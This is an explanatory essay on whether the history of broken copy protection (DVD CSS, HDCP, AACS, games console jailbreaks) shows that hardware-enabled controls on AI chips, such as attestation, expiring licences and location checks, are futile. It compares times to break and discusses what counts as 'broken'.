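# Whether "DRM always gets broken" is the right lesson for AI chip governance

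## What does "DRM always gets broken" claim about AI chips?

Digital rights management (DRM) means technical measures that limit what the owner of a copy or a device can do with it. For example, some film discs play only on approved players, and some games consoles run only games their maker has signed. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM* also lists ebooks, the Fairplay system that makes songs on an iPhone harder to copy, and the browser technology that does the same for Netflix videos. Anderson notes that very similar techniques now hinder cheats in online games and protect users' data on cloud platforms.

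Researchers and legislators have recently proposed putting limits of this general kind into AI chips, the specialised processors that companies buy by the thousand to train and run AI models. One immediate reason is smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but officials have no reliable way to learn who holds a chip once it has left the exporter. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes one reported case in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

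A chip that reported its location, or that stopped working without a valid licence, would make that trick harder. Critics often reply that hackers have broken every copy protection the entertainment industry has devised and will break these controls too.

Some checks are already in use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their hardware. The software had been largely optional until then, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks a legal requirement. More ambitious designs, in which the chip itself enforces a rule, are still proposals.

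### How the checks would work

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into an AI chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the chip) that reports on the chip's use or location, or restricts it. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) extend the term to network cards and switches. They also note that some mechanisms need no new hardware, because a firmware or driver update could use existing security features.

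The foundation is a root of trust, a small part of the chip that runs first when the power comes on and that designers trust without a check. It checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the firmware and lets the firmware start only if the signature is genuine. The firmware then checks the next layer of software in the same way, so a flaw in the root undermines every layer above it.

Remote attestation builds on this by letting a chip prove to a distant party, through a signed report, what software it is running. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the chip generates a pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public, and the verifier receives the public key in advance. The chip takes measurements of itself, such as which firmware it has loaded, and signs them with the private key. The verifier then uses the public key to confirm that the report came from that chip and that nobody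 altered it on the way. This works only if the private key stays inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could sign false reports in the chip's name.

An operating licence adds enforcement. It is a signed, expiring permission, and the chip stops or slows down without it. Some designs renew the licence periodically, while in others it expires after the chip has done a set amount of computation. Before renewing it, the issuer can require an acceptable attestation report and can also require the owner to install a security update.

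Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys a thousand licensed chips. At each renewal, every chip sends its signed report and answers a timed signal from servers in known places. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that designers prefer these signals to GPS because an owner can fake GPS and it often doesn't work inside a data centre. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply takes time *t* to come back, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer than it is. If the chips have gone to China, the replies come back too late, the issuer withholds the next licence, and the chips stop working when the current one expires.

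The keys and the checking code sit inside a machine that the smuggler owns and can open up at leisure, which is the same problem that copy protection has.

### Where the comparison came from

Supporters of the idea were the first to point to consumer devices. In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published *Secure, Governable Chips* at CNAS, arguing that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features. They wrote that such features keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone. Google uses them to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised, and many multiplayer games rely on a security component, the Trusted Platform Module, to prevent cheating. They also compared the operating licence to "the product licenses required to unlock proprietary software", which comes very close to calling it DRM.

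Google owns the machines it checks and wants the check to work, so its case shows that attestation is practical at scale but is little evidence of whether it can withstand an owner who wants to defeat it. The iPhone and the games are closer to the case of AI chips, because the person holding the device may well want to get round the lock. Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote that existing technologies "need to be hardened" because commercial versions do not typically have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. How much hardening they need depends on whether the setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. They estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security.

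The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) replied in April to this report and to a similar one from RAND, a research organisation. He wrote that the proposals may sound like DRM because the idea is "conceptually very similar in its design, enforcement mechanisms, and implementation". He argued that a firmware mechanism would be cheap and flexible but open to the same kinds of flaw as other software. A hardware mechanism would be harder to defeat but cost more per chip, and a state that could buy many of the devices would usually still defeat it. Flaws would also be awkward to fix because the adversary would have the chips. Rohlf argued that we should assume an adversary will find and exploit any flaw, so the implementation "must be near perfect to provide long term value".

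Rohlf's claim is narrower than the slogan. He acknowledges that the iPhone's Secure Enclave, an isolated security processor that the CNAS report offers as a counterexample, has largely held up in recent years, but he argues that anyone trying to escape an export-control regime will spend far more on the attempt than any iPhone hacker has. The words "long term" also leave room for a flawed mechanism to be useful for a while. He would accept an imperfect mechanism, but asks that the cost of an attack rise at least in step with the number of chips attacked.

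Neither side thinks today's commercial protections would stop a determined state. They disagree about whether engineering can close that gap, and perhaps about how much of it needs closing.

A month later, Jai Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* called such controls "a kind of technological protection measure", a broader term that includes DRM. Vipra objects mostly to how they affect control and ownership. By her account, DRM has locked customers in to particular providers, concentrated markets and made some material impossible to preserve. She also expects hardware controls to miss their original aims, but because the countries they target will build their own chip industries, whereas Rohlf's objection is about whether the protection would hold. The two objections are compatible, as they are for films and music, where pirates escape the restrictions and paying customers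 live with them.

Later sceptics have often argued on other grounds. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research gaps, comes closest to Rohlf, cautioning that evidence for the practical success of tamper-proofing "has been limited". Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, judged mandatory chip tracking not currently viable. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster has since said that Nvidia staff told him privately the company could do it. Hoefer and the association question whether tracking is ready. Settling that would not answer the DRM objection, because a mechanism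 could be ready to ship and still be easy to defeat.

### The objection as an argument

Spelled out, the objection runs roughly as follows.

1. Attackers have broken every DRM scheme.
2. Hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips are the same kind of thing as DRM.
3. Therefore attackers will break hardware-enabled mechanisms.
4. Therefore hardware-enabled mechanisms are not worth building.

Premise 1 is a historical claim, and even a defender of console security has stated it bluntly. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about the security of Microsoft's Xbox One, Tony Chen (2019) said that since the first Atari, "every single game console has been successfully modified to enable piracy". He then said the trend had ended, because the Xbox One and Sony's PS4 had been on sale for close to six years without a crack that allowed piracy. If he was right, the premise already needed a qualification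 in 2019.

Premise 2 is plausible in one important respect, because the person with a motive to defeat the protection also has the device. That may not be enough, since AI chips and games consoles differ in price, in who attacks them and in what the defender can do afterwards, and any of these differences might weaken the inference. Even if both premises are granted, step 3 is an induction, so a long run of failures makes the next one likely but not certain.

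The real gap is between 3 and 4. That attackers will one day break a protection does not show that nobody should build it. To get there the argument needs a further premise:

3a. A protection that eventually falls has failed.

People rarely state 3a, I suspect because it looks too obvious for films and songs, where one unprotected copy can supply the whole world. It is much less obvious for chips, which nobody can copy by downloading. O'Gara and colleagues observe that data and algorithms are easy to duplicate and share, whereas hardware is a physical resource.

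Some proponents have nevertheless set themselves a standard close to 3a. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes mechanisms for AI chips that should resist tampering even by states. By that standard, a single successful attack by a state would count as failure, and DRM's record would be discouraging. More modest proposals need not meet the same standard.

### Four meanings of "broken"

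There is a second difficulty. The argument works only if "broken" means the same thing all the way through, and people use the word for at least four different situations:

1. One expert has defeated one device once.
2. A public method exists, which other experts could follow.
3. Ordinary users can apply the method.
4. People use it widely while the product still matters.

They can be far apart. The Xbox One went on sale in 2013, and *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a RE//verse conference talk, broke it in the first two senses long after its successor had gone on sale. Saying only that the Xbox One "was broken in the end" leaves out both the delay and the senses in which it was broken.

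If "broken" means that one expert has defeated one device, premise 1 is most plausible, but 3a is hard to accept because a protection defeated once in a laboratory may still work everywhere else. If "broken" means that a break is widely used while the product still matters, 3a becomes reasonable, but premise 1 becomes a far stronger claim about history and might well be false. Much of the slogan's force comes from using the first meaning to list broken systems and the second to conclude that they failed.

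The chip proposals could still fail, because attacks on AI chips need not pass through the four stages in order. A consumer hack usually reaches the public because somebody publishes it. A government or large company could keep its method secret and use it on every chip it owned, reaching something like the fourth stage without the second or third. A lack of published attacks would then be weak evidence of security.

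Defeating a single chip achieves little for someone who wants to train a leading AI model, because developers typically use more than 100,000 high-end chips to do so, according to O'Gara and colleagues. But even a few defeats would do real damage to proposals that cap the number of chips an owner may link together. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could form a bridge between clusters that the cap is meant to keep apart.

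If 3a is too strict, a protection needs some other test of success. That test could be delay (whether the protection holds until most of the value of breaking it has gone), attacker cost (whether defeating enough chips costs more than the attacker stands to gain), or detection (whether the defender notices a break in time to respond). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for a detection standard modelled on International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which would aim for evidence of tampering rather than absolute tamper-proofing. Aarne, Fist and Withers suggested something similar in 2024. They thought that where inspectors can visit from time to time, it might be enough that any attempt to tamper with a chip leaves a mark its owner cannot remove.

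## Why is copy protection on films, discs and games so often defeated?

A publisher who sells a film on disc has to let the customer watch it. The publisher can encrypt the disc, but the customer's player then needs a key to decrypt it. Every customer therefore has both the encrypted film and, somewhere inside the player, the key to it.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, argued that better encryption could not stop DVDs from being copied. A skilled owner can look for the key in the player or capture the film after the player has decrypted it. Schneier accepted that the encryption scheme would work inside truly tamperproof hardware but called such hardware "largely a myth".

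### When the adversary owns the device

Earlier that year, Schneier and Shostack (1999), in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, had analysed the same problem in smart cards, which are plastic cards with a small computer inside. An ordinary desktop computer's processor, data and screen usually belong to one owner, who has no reason to attack himself. A smart card splits these roles between several parties, and each split makes a new attack possible. With a prepaid phone card, for example, the customer carries the card but the phone company owns the data on it, so a customer who could rewrite the balance could in effect create money.

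The card has to keep its holder out with very little control over its surroundings. The holder can take it into a laboratory, run whatever experiments he likes, and destroy some cards to learn how the others work. He also has no deadline, unlike a thief, who has to finish before the owner misses the card. Schneier and Shostack reported that attacks by cardholders had worked particularly well against the cards that unlock pay television.

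They doubted that tougher cards were the best answer and preferred to remove the split. A phone company could keep the balance in its own database and put only an account number on the card. A film publisher can't do the same, because the film has to reach the customer's screen. AI chips fall in between, because the issuer of an operating licence can keep its records and clock on its own servers, but the chip's keys and checking code stay with the owner.

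All this explains why a determined owner can often get in, but it explains little about how long that takes or how far the damage spreads. Schneier wrote in *Attack Trees* (1999) that the word "security" has little meaning unless we also know "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?"

### DVDs and CSS

Film studios adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS) in 1996 to protect films on DVD and began selling DVDs in early 1997, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000). Hundreds of manufacturers got licences to build players that would show a film but not copy it.

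Each DVD had its own key. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) describes how the disc carried 409 copies of that key, each locked with a different player key. A player tried its own keys until one worked. This let any licensed player play any disc, as customers expected, but it also meant that anyone who learned a single player's key could open every DVD.

In late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two pseudonymous people he had met online reverse engineered a licensed DVD player and found the encryption algorithm and keys. They wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the protection from DVDs, and Johansen posted it on his website. The studios noticed in October and sued in January 2000. By July the main defendant's site linked to nearly five hundred others that offered the program.

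The studios' expert used DeCSS, a DVD decryption program, to decrypt a shop-bought copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes. With more work, he could compress such a film to fit on a blank CD costing about a dollar. The district court compared the release of DeCSS to printing a bank vault's combination in a national newspaper, and added that replacing the protection on DVDs would be far harder than resetting a lock. More than five million American households already owned DVD players.

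The studios might still have recovered by pressing new discs without the stolen key, but Stevenson's analysis, which appeared in November, showed that this would not work. He found the cipher so weak that a home computer could recover a disc's key in under 18 seconds without any player key. CSS used a key of only 40 bits to comply with American export rules on encryption, and Stevenson showed that the cipher was even weaker than that length implied.

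CSS, the copy protection on DVDs, failed for two reasons. Customers had the players, which contained the keys, so somebody was likely to extract one. The cipher was also weak, an ordinary mistake that Schneier blamed on the industry's habit of designing such systems in secret. CSS is good evidence that owners can extract keys, but we can't infer much from it about how long a well-made system would last.

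### Video cables and HDCP

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between devices such as a disc player and a television, and lets each device check that the other has a licence. In September 2010 somebody posted its master key online, and Intel confirmed that the key was genuine (Dark Reading, *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*).

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy explained the consequences in *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*. Every HDCP device has a public key, which anyone may know, and a private key, which only that device should hold. A central authority uses the master key to compute each private key from the matching public key. When two devices connect, each combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same secret. A made-up private key produces a different secret, so the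 connection fails.

Once the master key was public, anyone could generate device keys as the authority did. An eavesdropper could work out the private keys of two devices and read the video passing between them, and an unlicensed manufacturer could make keys that every other device would accept. Cancelling individual keys would not have helped much, because a forger could always compute more. The system was vulnerable even without the leak, because the keys in separate devices were not independent of one another. In 2001 Crosby and colleagues had explained how to reconstruct the master key from a modest number of them.

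The practical effects were probably small. *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quoted a report saying that using the key required custom hardware, so the studios had more to fear from black-market devices than from another program like DeCSS. According to TechSpot, Intel expected its licensees to keep using HDCP and expected the law to deal with anyone who sold such devices. Pirates also had less need to capture films from the cable by then, because they could already copy them from the discs. *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012) notes that the replacement, version 2, uses standard encryption.

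An AI chip maker can avoid HDCP's fault by giving each chip an independent key. But the maker also signs the firmware, usually with one key for a whole product line. Anyone who stole that key could make altered firmware, without opening a chip, that every chip in the line would accept as genuine.

### Blu-ray and AACS

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray discs and their defunct rival HD DVD, came before the HDCP leak but had a better plan for failure. *AACS*, a 2007 series of blog posts from CITP, explained that the system could give each player its own set of keys. If an attacker published one player's keys, the authority behind AACS could revoke them, meaning that publishers would encrypt new discs so that those keys no longer opened them but other players' keys still did.

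Attackers began with software players on ordinary computers. From about December 2006 they published title keys, each of which opens a single film. In February 2007 a forum member calling himself Arnezami extracted a more powerful key. CITP reported that this key apparently opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market, because of a quirk in how the authority had chosen keys for the early discs.

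The authority responded as its designers had planned, but slowly. Its agreement with manufacturers required ninety days' notice before it revoked a player's keys, so the first discs to block the leaked keys were not due in shops until late May. Customers who got them early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked. Before the official release, however, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying software to open the new discs. According to CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently taken a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had revoked all the others.

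The authority could find and revoke that key too, but only after another ninety days. Even without the notice period, making and shipping new discs would have taken several weeks. In another post on the centre's blog, Freedom to Tinker, the Princeton researchers guessed that attackers would need weeks to crack a new player and the authority would need months to respond. They said they had little data, but a speaker from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, similarly reported that SlySoft was breaking the updates faster than the authority could issue them. He was speaking in 2007 at an event of the CCC, a German hackers' association.

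Revocation also had drawbacks for the defender. EFF pointed out that honest users of the affected software had to upgrade or lose the ability to play new discs. CITP described how revocation could also make matters worse. Suppose an attacker keeps a player's keys secret and releases title keys for a few films each week. If the authority revokes the player's keys, he has no more reason to hide them, so he publishes them and unlocks every older disc. The authority may therefore prefer to tolerate the slow release of title keys, and a clever attacker will release them just slowly enough to avoid revocation.

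AACS limited some of the damage, since revoked keys were useless on later discs. But they still opened every disc made before the revocation, and revoking them did nothing to protect films that pirates had already decrypted. The defender also has more trouble tracing the source when people share the decrypted film itself. *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts* calls an authority that relies only on tracing and revoking keys "entirely powerless" in that case, because the copy carries no information about whose keys opened it.

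### Why one copy is enough

Four Microsoft researchers, Peter Biddle, Paul England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman, had set out the underlying argument in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copies, from swapping discs with friends to file-sharing networks. They made three assumptions:

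1. Some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

If all three hold, a protection that stops almost everyone is still not enough, because once one expert extracts the film, everyone else can get it from the network.

Suppose a million people own a protected film and each independently has a one in 100,000 chance of extracting an unprotected copy. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 99.995%. If the protection were ten times harder to defeat, so that each owner's chance was one in a million, the chance that at least one succeeds would still be about 63%.

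The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, because how easily people can share copies might matter more than how strong the protection is. Biddle and colleagues thought that even weak protection would be highly effective if people could share only within small, isolated groups, since a copy made in one group would never reach the others. They expected even sophisticated protection to fail if all interested users could share instantly.

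They were writing about mass-market goods and excluded industrial and military secrets. They also thought that goods sold to corporations faced less of a threat, because companies mostly try to stay within the law. That may be true of most buyers of AI chips, but not of a shell company set up to smuggle them.

### Files, tools and single devices

The harm from a break depends largely on what other people can get from it. When someone breaks the protection on a film, other people can get an unprotected file that plays on any ordinary computer. They need no licensed player or skill to watch it, and later improvements to licensed players don't affect it.

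An expert may instead release an attack tool, as Johansen did with DeCSS. The tool lets other people repeat the break on their own discs or devices for as long as those remain vulnerable. If the expert can release neither a file nor a tool, the break unlocks only the expert's own device.

Once someone strips the protection from a PC game, it spreads much as a copied film does. Denuvo's protection is designed to delay this. A copied console game is less useful because an unmodified console won't run it. The pirate also needs a modified console, which requires either a tool or someone willing to modify each machine.

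An unlocked AI chip can't spread as a file. If a million chips faced the same odds as the film above, one in 100,000 each, the expected result would be ten unlocked chips and 999,990 locked ones. For the film, ten successes are nine more than the pirates need. For someone who wants to train a leading model on 100,000 chips, ten are next to nothing. (The trained model would itself be a file, but the attacker has to unlock enough chips to train it first.)

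Part of the problem that Schneier described also doesn't apply to chips, because a film player must eventually release the film, while a licence check has nothing to release. Biddle and colleagues similarly thought it easier to tie a program to one machine than to protect a film, because the program's maker only has to stop people altering the check, while the film's publisher has to hide secrets as well. An operating licence can work in the same way as the program check, since a chip needs only the issuer's public key to check a signature. Remote attestation, however, still depends on a secret inside the chip. Biddle and colleagues also observed that attackers had broken every software copy protection deployed up to then, so the comparison with software is only limited reassurance.

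The arithmetic treats each chip as a separate problem, but chips of the same model usually run the same firmware. If that firmware has a flaw that lets an owner skip the licence check, whoever finds it may be able to write a program that does so on every chip of that model. This is a class break, an attack that, once found, defeats every device of the same type with little extra work. In a per-device attack, the attacker has to repeat the work on each device. If unlocking a chip takes weeks in a laboratory, the hundredth chip may take almost as long as the first, but with a class break a company could unlock 100,000 chips about as easily as it installs an ordinary update.

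Because nobody can copy a chip, chip controls avoid one of the ways copy protection fails. They can still fail in another way, if a method that breaks one chip also works on the others. Biddle and colleagues called systems with this weakness "break-once, break everywhere", and judged that most commercial DRM had it.

A patch may not close the security hole. Requiring owners to install it before their licence is renewed puts pressure only on those who still need the licence. An owner whose chips already ignore the licence can keep the old firmware, much as revoked AACS keys still opened old discs. If the flaw is in code built permanently into the silicon, there may be no patch to install.

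Separate keys help up to a point. An attacker who extracts one chip's key might use a computer in Malaysia to answer the timed signals while the chip runs in China. The issuer can cancel the key once it finds out. But if the attacker can use the same flaw to extract the next chip's key just as easily, cancelling keys one at a time achieves little. Independent Security Evaluators (2005) warned, in a review of a different disc protection, that revocation schemes such as AACS did not deal adequately with the compromise of a whole class of devices.

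AACS's designers tried to contain such breaks by giving hardware players and software players different kinds of key. The EFF speaker at the CCC event explained that, as a result, a class break against living-room players would not yield keys that worked with ordinary PC drives. A chip maker could similarly vary keys and firmware between product lines, but it would then have more versions to test and repair.

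## How long did each scheme hold, and did all of them fall?

Games consoles resemble AI chips more closely than films do, because a pirate has to defeat the console's security as well as copy the game. The console's maker also controls the start-up code, signs the software and can send updates, much as a chip maker would.

Time to break is the time from a product's release to its first public defeat. The table below uses two definitions of defeat. Under the first, a console falls when an outsider publicly runs code on it that its maker hasn't approved, even if the code controls only a small part of the machine. Under the second, it falls when ordinary owners can play copied games made for that console. By 5 December 2026, all eleven consoles had fallen under the first definition and nine under the second.

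The numbers in parentheses are months since release. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and a hypervisor is a layer beneath it that keeps programs apart. The boot ROM is start-up code permanently stored in the chip, usually as part of the root of trust.

| Console | Release | First unauthorised code | First widely usable piracy | What failed | Did the maker close the hole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
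| Xbox | Nov 2001 | Early 2002 (4) | Mid-2002 (6) | Secret start-up code; later, bugs in games | Partly; revised hardware also fell |
| Xbox 360 | Nov 2005 | Late 2006 (12) | May 2006 (6) | Disc drive; hypervisor; start-up check (2011) | Updates fixed the hypervisor; the 2011 flaw needed new hardware |
| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | Jan 2010 (38) | Aug 2010 (45) | Hypervisor; USB handling; signing key | An update fixed the USB flaw; the key was hard to replace |
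| Wii | Nov 2006 | Dec 2006 (1) | Early 2007 (3) | Disc drive; bugs in games; start-up code | Updates fixed some flaws; later consoles had corrected start-up code |
| 3DS | Feb 2011 | Jan 2013 (23) | Aug 2013 (30) | System software; later, boot ROM | Updates fixed the early flaws but not the boot ROM |
| PS Vita | Dec 2011 | 2012 (about 9) | Aug 2016 (56) | Applications; kernel | Yes, by updates, but hackers found new flaws |
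| PlayStation 4 | Nov 2013 | Oct 2014 (11) | Jan 2018 (50) | Browser; kernel | Yes, by updates, but hackers found new flaws |
| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | Mid-2024 (128) | None known (over 156) | Kernel; boot ROM (2026) | An update fixed the kernel but can't fix the boot ROM |
| Switch | Mar 2017 | Mar 2017 (under 1) | June 2018 (15) | Browser; boot ROM | Only new hardware fixed the boot ROM |
| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | Oct 2022 (23) | Sept 2026 (70) | Applications; kernel | Updates fix each flaw, but hackers keep finding more |
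| Xbox Series X/S | Nov 2020 | Mid-2024 (44) | None known (over 72) | Kernel | Yes, by an update |

Some of these dates are debatable. The Wii's one month comes from *Console Hacking 2010*, a talk by the hacker group fail0verflow (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010). That figure probably refers to code that ran in the Wii's mode for older GameCube games, because nobody publicly showed native Wii code until December 2007. In November 2021, hackers posted signs that they had control of the PlayStation 5, eleven months before anyone published a method.

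People played pirated games on the Xbox 360 before anyone had run unauthorised code on it. Hackers altered the disc drive to accept copied discs, and the console ran the games because they still carried Microsoft's genuine signature.

### Where the flaw was

Whether a maker can recover depends largely on where the flaw is. In 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the Switch's boot ROM, according to *Breaking the console*, an engineer's history of console security on sergioprado.blog. Nintendo couldn't change that code on the millions of consoles it had already sold, so those remain permanently vulnerable, and only a later version of the chip removed the flaw. The public attacks on the PlayStation 4 instead went through ordinary software after the console had started normally, so Sony could close each hole with an update.

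The security of every PlayStation 3 depended on a private key that Sony used to sign software. The signing method was sound, but it required a fresh random number for each signature, and Sony used the same number every time. Anyone with two signatures could therefore calculate the key without breaking into Sony. The fail0verflow group revealed the mistake in December 2010. George Hotz, a well-known hacker, then published the key, which let people sign software that the consoles would accept as Sony's own.

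### Two medians

Under the first definition, the median time to break is 12 months, which is the Xbox 360's time. The eleven times range from under one month for the Switch to 128 months for the Xbox One. Under the second definition, the median is 45 months, which is the PlayStation 3's time.

If we date the Wii's break to December 2007, the median rises only from 12 months to 13. It depends much more on how much control an attacker must have for us to count a break. If we require kernel control, the Vita's date moves from 2012 to July 2016, the PlayStation 4's moves from October 2014 to December 2015, and the median rises to about 23 months.

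The PlayStation 5 is the main source of uncertainty in the piracy figure. Some owners who had kept very old firmware could play copied games before September 2026, and counting them would lower the median to between 30 and 45 months.

Newer consoles have usually resisted piracy for longer. The four released before 2011 lasted a median of 6 months, while the seven released since have a median of 56 months. These groups are small and have obvious exceptions, such as the PlayStation 3, which lasted 45 months, and the Switch, which lasted only 15. Still, the difference makes the early failures a doubtful guide to what a modern design can do.

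Many older machines also had little protection to break. The Atari 2600 could not check whether a cartridge was genuine, according to sergioprado.blog, although Chen of Microsoft described every console since the first Atari as more or less designed to prevent piracy. The first PlayStation checked the disc but not the code on it, so a cheap added chip could defeat it by faking the disc check. Such cases add to the list of broken consoles, but we can learn little from them about signed software and a hardware root of trust.

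### Was the PlayStation 4 broken by 2019?

Chen's 2019 claim that the PlayStation 4 was still uncracked conflicts with press accounts, which date its jailbreak to 2016. (A jailbreak removes the maker's limits on what software a device will run.)

There are at least four defensible answers:

- October 2014, when hackers first ran code through the console's browser.
- 2016, when a method of installing the Linux operating system on consoles with old firmware became public.
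- January 2018, when owners of consoles with old firmware could play copied games.
- Not yet, if only a break of the hardware root of trust counts. sergioprado.blog knows of no widely documented public break of that kind.

Chen's claim is hard to defend as he worded it, because people were playing pirated PlayStation 4 games well over a year before his talk. He may have meant only consoles with current firmware, or only the hardware. The same ambiguity would arise if an AI chip's root of trust held but a bug in its driver let owners skip the licence check. The chip's designers could truthfully report that nobody had broken the hardware, even though the licence had stopped working.

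### Did hackers only want to run Linux?

The talk by bushing and colleagues included a table of thirteen devices, listing each one's security features, how long it took to hack and what the hackers wanted. The iPad lasted one day and the iPhone eleven days. Most consoles lasted a year or less, but the PlayStation 3 lasted four years.

In *Playstation 3 Hacking*, Michael Steil (2010) explains that he presented an earlier version of this table in 2007 to argue that "Linux Is Inevitable". He held that the hackers behind every break on his list wanted to install Linux or run homebrew (programs written by hobbyists). Piracy followed as a side effect, because removing the lock for hobbyists also removed it for pirates.

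His main evidence was the PlayStation 3, which Sony sold with an option called Other OS that let owners install Linux. In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without the option, and in January 2010 Hotz got into the hypervisor. In April Sony released an update that removed Other OS from older consoles, and owners had to install it to go online. In August a company announced a USB device that let owners run copied games. The programme of 27C3, the hackers' congress where fail0verflow spoke, also dated the first PlayStation 3 hacks to soon after the removal of Other OS.

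bushing and colleagues therefore restarted the clock when Sony closed the console to Linux, which cut its time from four years to 12 months and brought it into line with the Xbox 360. Steil went further and wrote that without the removal, the PlayStation 3 would have been the first system that nobody hacked at all.

The dates fit this account, but they come from a single console, and choosing a new starting point afterwards makes a good fit easier to get. Pirates had wanted to break the PlayStation 3 since 2006, whether or not it ran Linux. Steil accepted that piracy seemed to have been a key motive for the USB device. Readers of his article objected that piracy had also driven many of the other breaks, and that he had left out the Xbox 360's disc-drive hack. Another reader replied that the hack didn't run unauthorised code and so didn't belong in the table. Including it would have halved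 the Xbox 360's listed time before it was broken and changed the motive from Linux to piracy.

Even the date the PlayStation 3 was broken depends on which attack we count. *The Sony PlayStation 3 hack deciphered* (Borza, 2011) describes a series of attacks, each using what hackers had learned from the last.

A weaker version of Steil's claim is more convincing, namely that how long a console survives depends on how many capable people want to break it as well as on how good its protection is. Steil thought the GameCube had rather weak security, yet it lasted 12 months, three times as long as the better-protected Xbox, which came out at about the same time. He explained that most hackers neglected the GameCube until they had finished with the Xbox. An AI chip could similarly look secure because nobody has yet had a strong reason to attack it.

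### The newest consoles

Hackers published a way to run code on the PlayStation 5 in October 2022. Almost four years later, Parreno (2026), in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon*, wrote that the console might "finally" be getting jailbroken. "Finally" makes sense if a console counts as jailbroken only when most owners can use the method. Earlier methods needed old firmware, while the new one, Relapse, apparently worked on most versions except the newest, which had been out only a couple of weeks. According to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026), most consoles then in shops were vulnerable, and Relapse could run a pirated copy of a game released that month.

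In October Sony responded to the jailbreak by requiring anyone who wanted to go online to install firmware 14.10, which closes the holes the jailbreak used, according to Frank's *PS5-Jailbreak oder PSN?* (2026). Owners had to choose between a jailbroken console and online play. The same month a developer showed what appeared to be an attack on the kernel of version 14.10 but kept the method private. Sony then released version 14.20, and Harper's *Sony Patches PS5 Again* (2026) reported early evidence that hackers had gained partial control of it within hours. By 3 December Sony had issued its fourth update in six weeks, according to VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026).

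Nintendo's Switch 2, which is too new for the table, went on sale in June 2025. The security researcher Sammy Hajhamid published its first public jailbreak 16 months later, on 22 October 2026. The jailbreak was limited, because owners needed a computer and had to repeat the process after every restart. They also needed a particular program, which disappeared from Nintendo's American and European shops soon after the news. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) reported that an update on 10 November apparently closed the hole, after the method had worked on up-to-date consoles for 19 days.

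Hajhamid needed only about two weeks, because OpenAI's coding agent Codex did much of the work, according to TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026). Almost all the times in the table date from years when hackers had no such help, so a similar design may not last as long now. Makers can also use AI to look for flaws before releasing a product, and it isn't clear which side will gain more.

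### Systems that nobody has broken yet

The Xbox Series X/S has gone 72 months since its release without known widespread piracy. We can record 72 months only as a lower bound on its time to break, because pirates may succeed next month or never. Statisticians call such a record right-censored because observation ended before the event happened.

Leaving out the consoles whose records are still incomplete would make protection look weaker than it is, because those are the ones that have held. Dropping the Xbox One and the Xbox Series X/S from the piracy column lowers the median from 45 months to 30 for the remaining nine consoles.

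The opposite mistake is to count an unbroken system as permanently secure. Steil's 2007 table marked the PlayStation 3 "not yet" broken when it had been on sale for about a year. It was broken within the next three years.

The median of 45 months won't change even if the two unbroken consoles are eventually broken, because both have already lasted longer than that. The Switch 2 is harder to include because its eventual time could fall on either side of the median. It has been on sale for 18 months, and in October TechSpot still described widespread piracy as something that could follow the jailbreak.

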